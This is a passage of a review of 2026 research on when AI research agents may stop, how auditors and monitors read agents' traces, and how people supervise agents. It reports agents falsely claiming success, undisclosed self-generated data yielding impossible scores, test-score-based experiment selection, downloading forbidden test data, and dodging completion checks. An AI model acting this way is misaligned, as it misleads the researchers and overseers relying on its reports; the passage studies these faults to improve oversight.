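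Researchers at the software company Salesforce removed the written conditions in a test on briefings about ten business customers. The agent then made 224 public searches instead of 327, and 64 searches of internal records instead of 90. The share of the 124 checklist questions that received a detailed, usable answer fell from 82% to 74%. The written conditions therefore made the agent search longer, and the extra searching improved the briefings.

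This is a weak form of outside check, because the same agent writes the conditions and decides whether it has met them. In the Japanese example, the instruction for the step called for sources "such as" three named organisations, but the agent wrote conditions that allowed only those three and excluded academic papers. A search that followed this rule could miss a better forecast and still pass.

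In Liu's (2026) *When May an Agent Stop?*, a fixed contract and a conventional program determine whether the agent may stop. The contract, which the agent cannot change, lists every part the answer must contain, the people or places and dates it must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. To finish, the agent submits a certificate linking each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. The program then checks that the results exist and cover the right subject and dates, and repeats the calculations. If any check fails, the agent receives the reasons and must continue.

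Liu started agents at a point where their evidence was incomplete. They stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs with an existing controller that used more permissive checks, and in none with the certificate. With the certificate, agents also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92, so the program was not simply refusing everything. A language model that read the full trace did worse than the certificate on both kinds of error. It let agents stop too early in 18 of 66 runs and wrongly refused to let them finish in 21 of 66 runs that began with adequate evidence.

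The tasks were artificial, with answers a program could compute, such as totals and rankings, and most of the faults were ones the checks had been designed to catch. The certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer. The evidence could still be false, or the contract could set the wrong requirements. In the breakfast study, the program could check that the agent had included attendance figures for other schools and subtracted them correctly, but not whether those schools made a fair comparison.

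An agent may also satisfy a rule by changing the question. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a planner that maps out sub-questions, and software that rejects the planner's request to finish if any sub-question has no finding. One finding is enough, however weak, and the planner can also remove a sub-question instead of answering it. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, makes this harder by comparing the finished work with an approved research goal. If required analyses or reviews are missing, the software rejects the request to stop and lists the gaps for the agent.

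### Stopping when a search turns up nothing new

Written conditions are hard to set when nobody knows what there is to find. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues instead watch for signs that a search is no longer productive in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026). Their main signal is novelty, the share of documents in the latest results that the agent has not seen before. If a search returns five documents and four are familiar, its novelty is 0.2. Other signals measure how similar the latest query is to the previous one, how far it has drifted from the user's question, and how many of the question's criteria the evidence covers.

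After each search, a controller reads these signals and chooses whether to continue, intervene or stop. The controller is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with written guidance but no numerical thresholds. If it intervenes, another prompt produces an explanation of why the search is stuck and a different query.

In one test, the agent had to identify an actress who had been prosecuted and jailed, along with her second husband, over a play they produced in the early 1970s. Without the controller, the agent repeated general queries for 89 rounds and never found a relevant document. With the controller, an intervention suggested that the country might have been under political repression. A search about Turkey failed, but the next intervention led to a search about Greece under military rule, which retrieved five relevant documents at once. The agent found the answer, Tzeni Karezi, in 13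 rounds.

Soudani and colleagues tried the controller with seven agents on 830 difficult questions. On average, it cut the number of searches by 14 and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Tongyi-DR gained the most, with its searches falling from 78 to 34 and its accuracy rising from 38% to 48%. An agent that tended to stop too early made more searches with the controller and found many more of the relevant documents, but its accuracy hardly changed.

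On a smaller set of 74 questions, the controller halved one agent's searches but reduced the share of relevant documents it found from 52% to 43%. The paper's statement that performance improved or held steady for every agent does not account for this drop. Low novelty in search results can mean either that an agent is stuck or that it is checking its work. In one case, an agent had found the right film and ran one more query to check for other candidates. The query returned familiar documents, so the controller ended the search, and the final answer never named the film.

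High novelty doesn't show that a search is covering what it needs to either, because the breakfast agent could keep finding new articles about school meals without ever looking at the other schools' attendance. The coverage signal is meant to catch such omissions, and it generally helped when the criteria came from the question itself. On two sets of questions where a language model had to write the criteria, the agents mostly did better without the signal.

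Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, looks for change in the agent's conclusions instead of its documents. The system tests a research hypothesis against published papers and keeps a list of claims, marking each as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. In every round, one prompt argues for the claims, another attacks them and a third settles their status. The system then asks the researcher about unresolved points, updates the list and calculates

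*C* = *m* / *n*

Here *m* is the number of claims whose status changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10, and *n* is the length of the longer of the old and new lists. The system stops when *C* is below 0.10, so with ten claims, a single change triggers another round.

Eze tested the rule on 40 hypotheses and called a stop premature if more than 30% of the claims were still unresolved. By that definition, 77.5% of the runs stopped prematurely, compared with 87.5% for a version that always ran one round and 85% for a version that ran up to three. These differences amount to three or four runs and could easily be chance. The rule did use far fewer model calls than the three-round version.

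No researcher took part in the test, and the system received an automatic reply each time that there was no additional context. In 36 of the 40 runs, nothing on the list then changed and the system stopped after one round. Its conclusions had settled because it had received no new information, not because the evidence was sufficient. The formula can also miss large changes, because it only compares claims with identical wording. If the system reworded every claim and reversed every verdict, *m* would be zero and the search would end.

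### An alarm based on the harness's records

An agent that makes steady progress towards a wrong answer may not trigger any of these stopping rules, and its own report may not reveal the error. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 computer tasks, such as editing a presentation or changing settings in a browser. It fully solved 290. Of the 71 it failed, it claimed success on 64, ran out of steps on six, and was stopped by a content filter on one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

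The problem was partly due to the agent's instructions, which reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. In four runs, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check. Claims of success were also less reliable later in a run. Those made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after fifty steps.

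Relying on an agent to signal that it has finished causes other errors too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replayed 336 recorded sessions under two rules. When the agent had to give the signal, 114 sessions ended correctly and 62 reached a dead end because the agent had left it out. When the harness controlled the ending, 164 sessions ended correctly.

Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that uses records the harness already keeps. These include how much text the agent produces, how long each step takes, whether the screen shows anything new, and whether the agent's reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". At each step *t*, the alarm combines them into a risk score *S*<sub>*t*</sub> and updates a running total:

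*W*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *S*<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.5)

The total builds up over a long stretch of trouble and falls back towards zero during ordinary steps. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

The researchers call the alarm certified, but the certificate covers only false alarms, not how many failures the alarm will catch. They set the threshold using successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, the alarm will go off in no more than 10% of successful runs of the same kind. The certificate applies only to the conditions in which they set the threshold. When they replaced the agent's planner with a stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

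In the main test, the alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 19 of the 290 successful runs. About three in five alarms were correct. Of the 312 runs with no alarm, 13% failed, compared with 20% of all runs, so the lack of an alarm is only modest evidence of success.

The alarm worked best on long tasks across several programs, where it caught 61% of failures. It caught none of the five failures in document editing and media playback, which mostly ended quickly and without visible trouble. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style and the result scored 0.29. The same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers gave it the right content. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. The breakfast agent's failure is of the same kind.

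An alarm is more useful for calling in help than for ending a run. Stopping at every alarm, with a slightly more sensitive threshold, would have cut the success rate from 80% to 72%, because some of the stopped runs would have recovered. The researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, inspect the run after an alarm and suggest a correction. They reran 70 failed tasks this way. The alarm triggered on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. When all 70 had a stronger planner from the start, 23 also succeeded.

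### Who sets the standard and where a person enters

The designs differ in how much of the decision they really take away from the agent.

| Design | Who sets the criterion | What applies it | Where a person enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and Paragiri | The researchers, through the contract | The same model as the agent, run separately | Before the run |
| *Don't Stop Early* | The agent, before each step | The agent | In writing the request |
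| Liu | The author of the contract | A conventional program | Before the run |
| Soudani and colleagues | The designers; a model in some tests of coverage | A separate model, the same as the agent's in two of seven cases | In writing the question |
| Eze | The designer, who chose the 10% limit | A formula applied to the system's own verdicts | Between rounds, but the test used an automatic reply |
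| Kumar and colleagues | The designers, who chose the signals and the false-alarm limit | A statistical program | Possibly after an alarm, but the test used another model |

A judge built on the same model as the agent probably shares some of its blind spots. If the model tends to treat catering companies' evaluations as reliable, the judge may do the same. A conventional program doesn't share those blind spots, but it will flag a caterer's interest in the result only if someone has written a rule for that. None of these experiments varied only the judge's model, so they don't show how much using a different model would help.

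A separate decision-maker can also share the agent's goal. In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026), one model chooses each investigation or ends the research, and a fresh agent carries out the investigation. Training the first model to improve a quick, approximate score also raised scores on the separate final evaluation in all four test environments. But where the two scores conflict, as the global and boreal scores did in the fire model, this training could teach the decision-maker to improve the approximate score at the expense of the final one.

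None of the six designs in the table had a person decide whether a run could end. People could make that decision without reading everything. If the computer-task alarms had gone to a supervisor, the supervisor would have had 49 runs to inspect instead of 361, but would have missed 41 failures. Other monitors pick out individual decisions for a person to check.

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) proposes involving people when an agent would depart from its plan. Researchers would declare in advance which choices the agent may make as results come in and when it must stop. Anything outside those limits would need an explicit amendment, or the agent would have to label the result exploratory and make a weaker claim. So far the software enforces only some of the rules for admitting and retrying experiments, and the early-stopping rules exist only as a specification.

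## What records of the agent's steps reveal that final reports do not

A monitor that controls when a run may end can read the agent's files during the run, but most people who rely on an agent's findings, such as journal reviewers or the school official, get only the finished report. To measure how much those readers miss, Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 the same research task, then compared the resulting papers with the code and logs behind them.

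### Four faults in an invented task

The task was to develop a program that labels rows of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, for example that a row must contain exactly three triangles and have a red fourth symbol. The researchers invented the task because language models are trained on so much of the web that they may have memorised the answers to any public dataset. Each dataset had training examples to learn from, validation examples for tuning the program, and test examples that should be used only once, to measure the final result.

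The researchers tested whether the systems would favour easy datasets by asking them to choose four from a list of 20. Each dataset came with a best known score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed at random from run to run. Picking at random would produce those four about once in 4,845 attempts. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the scores, and 18% when it could not.

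To detect training on the test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so no legitimate method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. According to the log of one run, a made-up dataset was quicker to work with. Readers of the papers could not have known that a score of 100% was impossible, because only the researchers knew about the flipped labels.

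The test for misuse of metrics used two invented measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers corrupted selected labels to make one measure look worse than the other. They found no sign that either system deliberately reported the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whichever measure looked better. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 used other measures instead of these two in 40% of its runs. These arbitrary choices could still mislead a reader who assumes there was a reason for them.

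The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. The researchers took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment appeared to do worst on the test data. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
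|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

In nearly half of the 200 trials with reversed scores, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment that had done worst on everything except the test. A paper based on that experiment would show a high test score without showing that it was the highest of five. Both systems date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

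### What an auditor gains from the trace

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Where the systems had produced too few examples, they inserted the fault by editing the code and logs. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written rules for recognising each fault. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

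With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy rose most for training on test data, from 45.5% to 80%, probably because the code shows directly which data a program trains on. Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed 22% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Those false accusations would matter more at a journal, where presumably fewer than half of all papers have any given fault. If one submission in ten had it, the auditor would flag about 8 faulty papers and 27 sound ones out of every 100, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. A clean result would be more reliable, since only about 3% of the papers it passed would have the fault.

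Newer systems also write papers that do not match their work. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five AI research systems had written about problems in computer engineering. They reran the solutions, looked up every reference and had a language model compare the described method with the code, none of which requires a full trace. The worst system for reproducibility reported a score that the researchers could reproduce in only 42% of its papers. The worst system for matching its code described the method it had actually used in only 20%. Simplified descriptions counted as matches, so the other 80% described a fundamentally different algorithm. The researchers' own system did best, with 14 of 15 papers matching their code, but they had designed it around these same checks.

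A full trace is of little use if the auditor cannot find the relevant entry. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the reports of each of three research agents and altered half of them to make the results look better. AI auditors then had to find the altered claims. The researchers scored the auditors from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding most of the false claims while flagging few true ones. With only the reports, the strongest auditor scored between 0.14 and 0.32. With the trace of the researchers' own agent, it scored 0.97.

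Scores were lower for the other two agents, even though their traces also contained the evidence. In one case, the altered report left out a warning that the same data had been used to choose a model and to measure its performance. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In another, three of the six auditors missed an inflated figure because the summary pointed to the file with the true value instead of stating it.

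The agent that Queen and colleagues built saves each research question with its result and the current version of the code, so researchers can return a run to an earlier state. In one run, the agent downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. An auditor traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers restored the state saved before the download and resumed the run with stricter controls.

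### Finding the decisions a person should check

Unlike the auditors in these audits, the supervisor of a long run usually does not know what kind of error to look for. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can pick out the consequential decisions that a user should verify. It covers software engineering and has three parts with 100 examples each.

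SpecGAP tests whether a monitor can identify decisions that the instructions leave open. The researchers take a program and its detailed specification, delete a few requirements from the specification, and ask the monitor which of the program's behaviours the remaining text does not settle. In their example, the deleted requirement says how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, and a different scoring rule could reverse the models' ranking.

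SilentSwap is about departures from the instructions. Each program contradicts its specification in five behaviours but still passes all its existing tests. For instance, the specification may require two answers to match exactly while the code accepts answers with similar meanings, which changes what the score measures.

FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. A monitor reads each session only up to the objection and must identify the decision that prompted it. In one example, the agent's cleanup routine risks deleting saved data that the user wants to keep.

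The evidence for one decision may be spread over many messages and files, so the researchers built a program that organises the record into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph before the monitor reads it. The program cuts the record into pieces, labels each with its source, and groups the pieces that belong to one activity. These pieces are the user's demand, the agent's actions and the agent's response in a session, or a condition, an operation and a result in code. The program then groups activities by task or function and links the groups, for example where one function calls another. The monitor reads a view of this graph, which for code contains the functions that match the specification and their direct neighbours.

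For the breakfast study, the graph could show side by side the official's question, the code that dropped the smallest schools and the sentence reporting a gain. The graph contains no language model and makes no judgements, so the monitor would have to notice that dropping the schools mattered.

Eight models served as monitors. Although they had been told that every session contained a target decision, the best score for naming it on the real sessions was only 0.51 out of 1 with the original record and 0.52 with the graph. A partly correct answer earned half a point. The graph helped more with finding evidence. With it, the best monitor cited a correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, up from 55%, and the best score for locating the changed code on SilentSwap rose from 0.56 to 0.71.

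For three of the monitors, the researchers examined every real session in which the monitor failed to give a full answer (between 55 and 66 out of 100, depending on the monitor and the judge). In every case, the relevant events were in the text the monitor had read, so missing evidence does not explain these failures. Longer sessions were harder for the monitors. When three monitors read the original records, they cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

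A separate test added sessions that contained nothing worth reporting, and asked monitors only whether there was a decision to disclose:

| Monitor | Decisions detected, original record | False alarms, original record | Decisions detected, with graph | False alarms, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

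GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert for nearly every session, so an alert from it gives a supervisor almost no information. GLM-5.3 with the graph is more useful to a busy supervisor, although it misses nearly half of the decisions. All the monitors ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph and a set of review instructions to Codex and tested it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a new version of a classifier got 90 of 120 answers right, compared with 86 for the original. Without the review, Codex delivered the new version and reported an improvement. With it, Codex traced the 80 added training examples to their source, found that 8 were altered copies of validation data, and kept the original classifier. In another task, Codex without the review tried one setting for one method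 and 167 for another, then recommended the second. With the review, it reported that the unequal effort made the comparison unfair. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace can show that an agent ignored something it had found. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a study of biomedical research agents, records separately which documents an agent retrieved, which it read and which sentences it cited. Two runs that measure equally well on quality can differ in all three. Such a record could show the school official that the university's evaluation appeared in the search results but the agent never opened it.

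The record would have no entry for the evaluation if no search returned it, or for a comparison the agent never considered. The official can notice such a gap in the record only if she already knows what should be there. Another way to find alternatives is to run more agents on the same question and compare their choices, as the m-value does for data analysis.

The trace also does not show which of the listed documents affected the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests this by taking a recorded search, deleting one of the ten documents the agent saw at some step, and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent then reaches a different answer, the missing document may be the reason. One replay is weak evidence when an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, so an auditor would need several, with and without the document. That is feasible for one suspicious source,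 but checking every document in a run would take many replays.

A trace also covers only one run. A researcher who ran an agent five times and submitted the result they liked best could supply a complete and accurate trace of that run, and it would not show that they had chosen it from five.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An agent's stated reasons are much easier to read than its code and tool output, but whether a reader can trust those reasons depends on what the reader wants to learn.

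Agents nearly always carry out the decisions they announce. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested agents playing poker in a simulator that provides a reference action for every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its announced decision 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. Their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. When Haiku misapplied a rule it had stated, its choice was too cautious in 99.5% of cases. Such a consistent bias looks more like an unstated preference than careless reasoning.

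The written reasoning can also affect the action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small models had to work out from a log whether a file was locked before moving it. When the lock had changed once, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning moved the locked file in 17 cases and the unlocked file in 4. With reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers substituted different reasoning, the action tended to follow the substitute.

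Other results suggest that an agent's written reasoning is only part of what causes its actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) found that an agent trained to compare possible actions chose correctly 86.5% of the time with written reasoning and 80.75% without it, so most of its choices did not need the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers could tell from a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they altered that activity to reverse the decision, the model often wrote a justification for the new one.

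These findings are compatible because a model may start with a leaning, write reasons that suit it and then act on those reasons. The written reasoning would then predict the action well without showing where the leaning came from. The immigration experiment with opposite beliefs is consistent with this, since an agent's belief seemed to affect when it looked for problems.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. For it to be useful, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), the model must need to write out its reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, and it must match the computation the model performs. A monitor must then catch problems in it that the model's actions alone would not reveal. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that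 of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible.

Outsiders may not see the agent's reasoning at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what developers let others see, OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Claude models omit it by default. An auditor can therefore rely more on what the harness records, such as queries, opened files, code and results.

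### Should journals require traces and code?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and actively audit the logs and code from research that AI systems conduct autonomously. Their results are a good reason to collect this material, since the auditor that read only the papers did no better than chance. The results give less guidance on who would do the auditing.

Reviewers could not read all the records of agents' steps. An average session in FeedbackTrace runs to about 54,000 tokens, which would take nearly three hours to read at 240 words a minute. The longest would take about 17 hours, and these are coding sessions, not whole research projects. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that each submission needs two or three volunteer reviewers from a pool that was already strained. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports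 that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT launched.

AI auditors would therefore have to do most of the reading, and because they raise the false alarms described above, someone would have to check their accusations. The auditors would also have to handle logs in many forms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still no standard way to analyse such records. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes linking every claim to its evidence, but warns that this is worthwhile only if it reduces reviewers' work "rather than adding another artifact reviewers ignore". It suggests giving reviewers the same papers with and without such links and timing how long they take to find unsupported claims. It would be sensible to run that experiment before any journal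 makes traces compulsory.

Kostakos (2026) proposes in *Ignore the Writing* that human reviewers read a 1,500-word brief and judge whether the research was worth pursuing, while models verify the experimental record in an appendix of unlimited length. This would spare the reviewers most of the reading. But nobody would clearly be responsible for noticing what the agent failed to investigate, because the brief may not mention it and the appendix would have no record of it.

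A requirement to submit traces would also depend on authors' honesty. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu compared journals with and without rules on AI use, and The Scientist reports that most articles with signs of AI use did not disclose it in either group. The study covered 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had a policy (*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, 2026). Authors who hide their use of an agent will not submit its trace, and those who disclose it could still edit the log, as Luo and colleagues did when they inserted faults for their test.

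Code is harder to fake in this way, because a journal can run it and compare the results with the paper. That check is also easy to automate, and it would have caught many of the problems that Meng and colleagues found. It makes sense to require code and data from everyone, whether or not they admit to using an agent. Traces could go into an archive, where auditors could sample them and reviewers could consult them when a result looks doubtful. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that the published record state for each claim whether a machine, an agent or a person checked it, and what they found. Readers would then know which claims nobody had examined, which they can't learn from a bare statement that the authors used AI.

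## Experiments with people supervising agents

Journal reviewers see an agent's work only after it is finished. A supervisor who follows a run in progress can also change it, if the software allows changes and the supervisor notices that one is needed. Developers have built plenty of software that allows changes, but experiments suggest that noticing when one is needed is harder.

### Controls for changing a run

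Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that operates a web browser, combines most of the available controls. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user can edit the agent's plan before work starts and take over the browser at any point. The agent must ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a payment. Each action in the displayed record links to a screenshot from that moment. The user can also supervise several runs at once.

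*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) gives users similar control over a research agent. The agent writes its plan into a shared to-do list and works through it. The user can pause the run, rewrite the list, reject a search result, or correct a script before the agent executes it, and then let the agent resume. In the breakfast study, the official could add "compare with schools that had no free breakfasts" while the agent was still reading about school meals. Some interfaces for agents that operate ordinary software also keep revised plans on screen, so the user can see when the agent has changed its approach.

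Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio on a standard set of questions for AI assistants, and it did about as well as the best competing systems. This suggests that adding controls doesn't have to make an agent less capable. But no human took part in the test, and they acknowledge they have not measured how much human intervention helps. They also warn that the user needs enough expertise to spot subtle errors, and that continuous monitoring is tiring.

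*InterDeepResearch* adds a way to trace a claim to its source. The system records which earlier results each action drew on. When the user selects a sentence, a separate agent searches the recorded results for supporting evidence, then searches whatever those were based on, until it reaches the original web page. The official could use this to find out that a favourable statement about the breakfasts came from the catering company.

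In the developers' worked example, a recruiter asks for the Chinese founders in a group of start-ups. She traces one name and realises that the agent is searching haphazardly, so she stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later she sees "file not found" errors, checks the list, and discovers that the agent has invented some of the company names. Both corrections improve the inquiry, but they depend on the recruiter knowing what a sensible search would look like.

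Fifteen frequent users of research agents then tried the system on tasks such as finding computer games built around AI. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.8 on average for showing what the agent was doing, 4.4 for letting them steer it and 4.3 for helping them navigate the material. Several complained that tracing a claim took too long, and some wanted to edit or delete information the agent had already collected.

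These ratings show that people liked the controls. The study had no comparison group and did not count the errors people found, so it cannot show that the controls made the research better. Two participants said that a graph of the agent's actions greatly increased their confidence. Greater confidence is an improvement only if they also became better at telling sound results from unsound ones.

### When involvement helps and when it does harm

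*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separately tested the effects of involving people in an agent's planning and in its execution. The study gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks in a simulation. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. About half the participants could edit the plans, while the rest had to accept them. Within each group, some participants then reviewed every action and could correct it, while others let the agent carry out the plan alone.

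The table gives the share of runs that ended with the right result.

| Task | Agent's original plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
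| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but involvement clearly mattered on three of the tasks. The currency task required two transactions. The agent's plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Reviewing its actions did not help, because the missing transaction never came up for review. Only people who could edit the plan could correct the fault, and at most 13% of them got the right result, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action limit and the interface had a button for splitting a step.

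For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the agent's actions helped here, although more than three quarters of the people who did so still ended up with the wrong trip.

Editing did harm when the plan was already correct. On the alarm task, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. The rate was 94% when He and colleagues excluded the plans that people had made worse, so bad edits account for nearly all of the drop. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans.

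A person therefore needs to know whether a plan is flawed before deciding to change it, and the participants were very poor at judging this. Among those who could not edit the plans, 81% to 97% said they trusted each correct plan to produce a correct outcome, and 79% to 97% said the same of each flawed one. At least 80% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. Being able to edit the plans did not improve these judgements and made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

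The agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of unsupervised runs despite a flaw in its plan, so trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, and a better model would presumably write fewer flawed plans. People would then have less to fix and more good plans that they could make worse.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person followed it. The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting those actions once they were visible.

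The two studies measured different things, so both sets of findings can be right. An agreed plan may keep an agent from running into problems even if the person's edits do not improve the plan. Chen and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended both on the controls they had and on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. This is a serious difficulty for research, where the risky moment may be a search that returns a plausible article, with no sign that a better one exists.

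### Checking an answer after the run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined the problem of recognition directly in three studies, each with 12 employees of the same large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once, including calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. Most often, six times in all, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed this only three times, and none of those three then found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant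 saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

Participants complained that the record of the agent's steps was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary for the second study. These were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged whether a finished answer was right. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the specification may have scored highest because its tasks were easier to check.

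For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click through to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

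| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

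The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data and corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The redesign had little effect on accuracy (*g* = 0.18). It made people faster when they correctly found an error (*g* = −0.65), but much more confident when they missed one (*g* = 0.85).

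Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the redesign did not help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

All these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no gain. For confidence in missed errors, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. But this increase deserves attention because a supervisor who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look further.

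### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. Judging work by its process seems sensible with a colleague, and it helped some participants find errors, for instance when the agent had skipped a necessary step.

A summary of an agent's process can reveal a bad plan, but it can look the same whether or not the agent carried out the plan properly. For the aquarium question, a sensible process is to find the ticket prices, add up four visits and subtract the cost of the annual passes. An agent that finds the child's price and an agent that guesses it could both produce this summary. In the second case, the reader approves the sound method and so accepts an answer that depends on a made-up price.

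More detail would reveal the guess, but it would also bring back the long record that people found hard to read. The flowchart was the summary most focused on process, and participants caught the fewest errors with it. With the specification, some participants felt lost without an account of what the agent had done and went back to the full record more often. Participants also took longer on average with the specification than with either of the other summaries.

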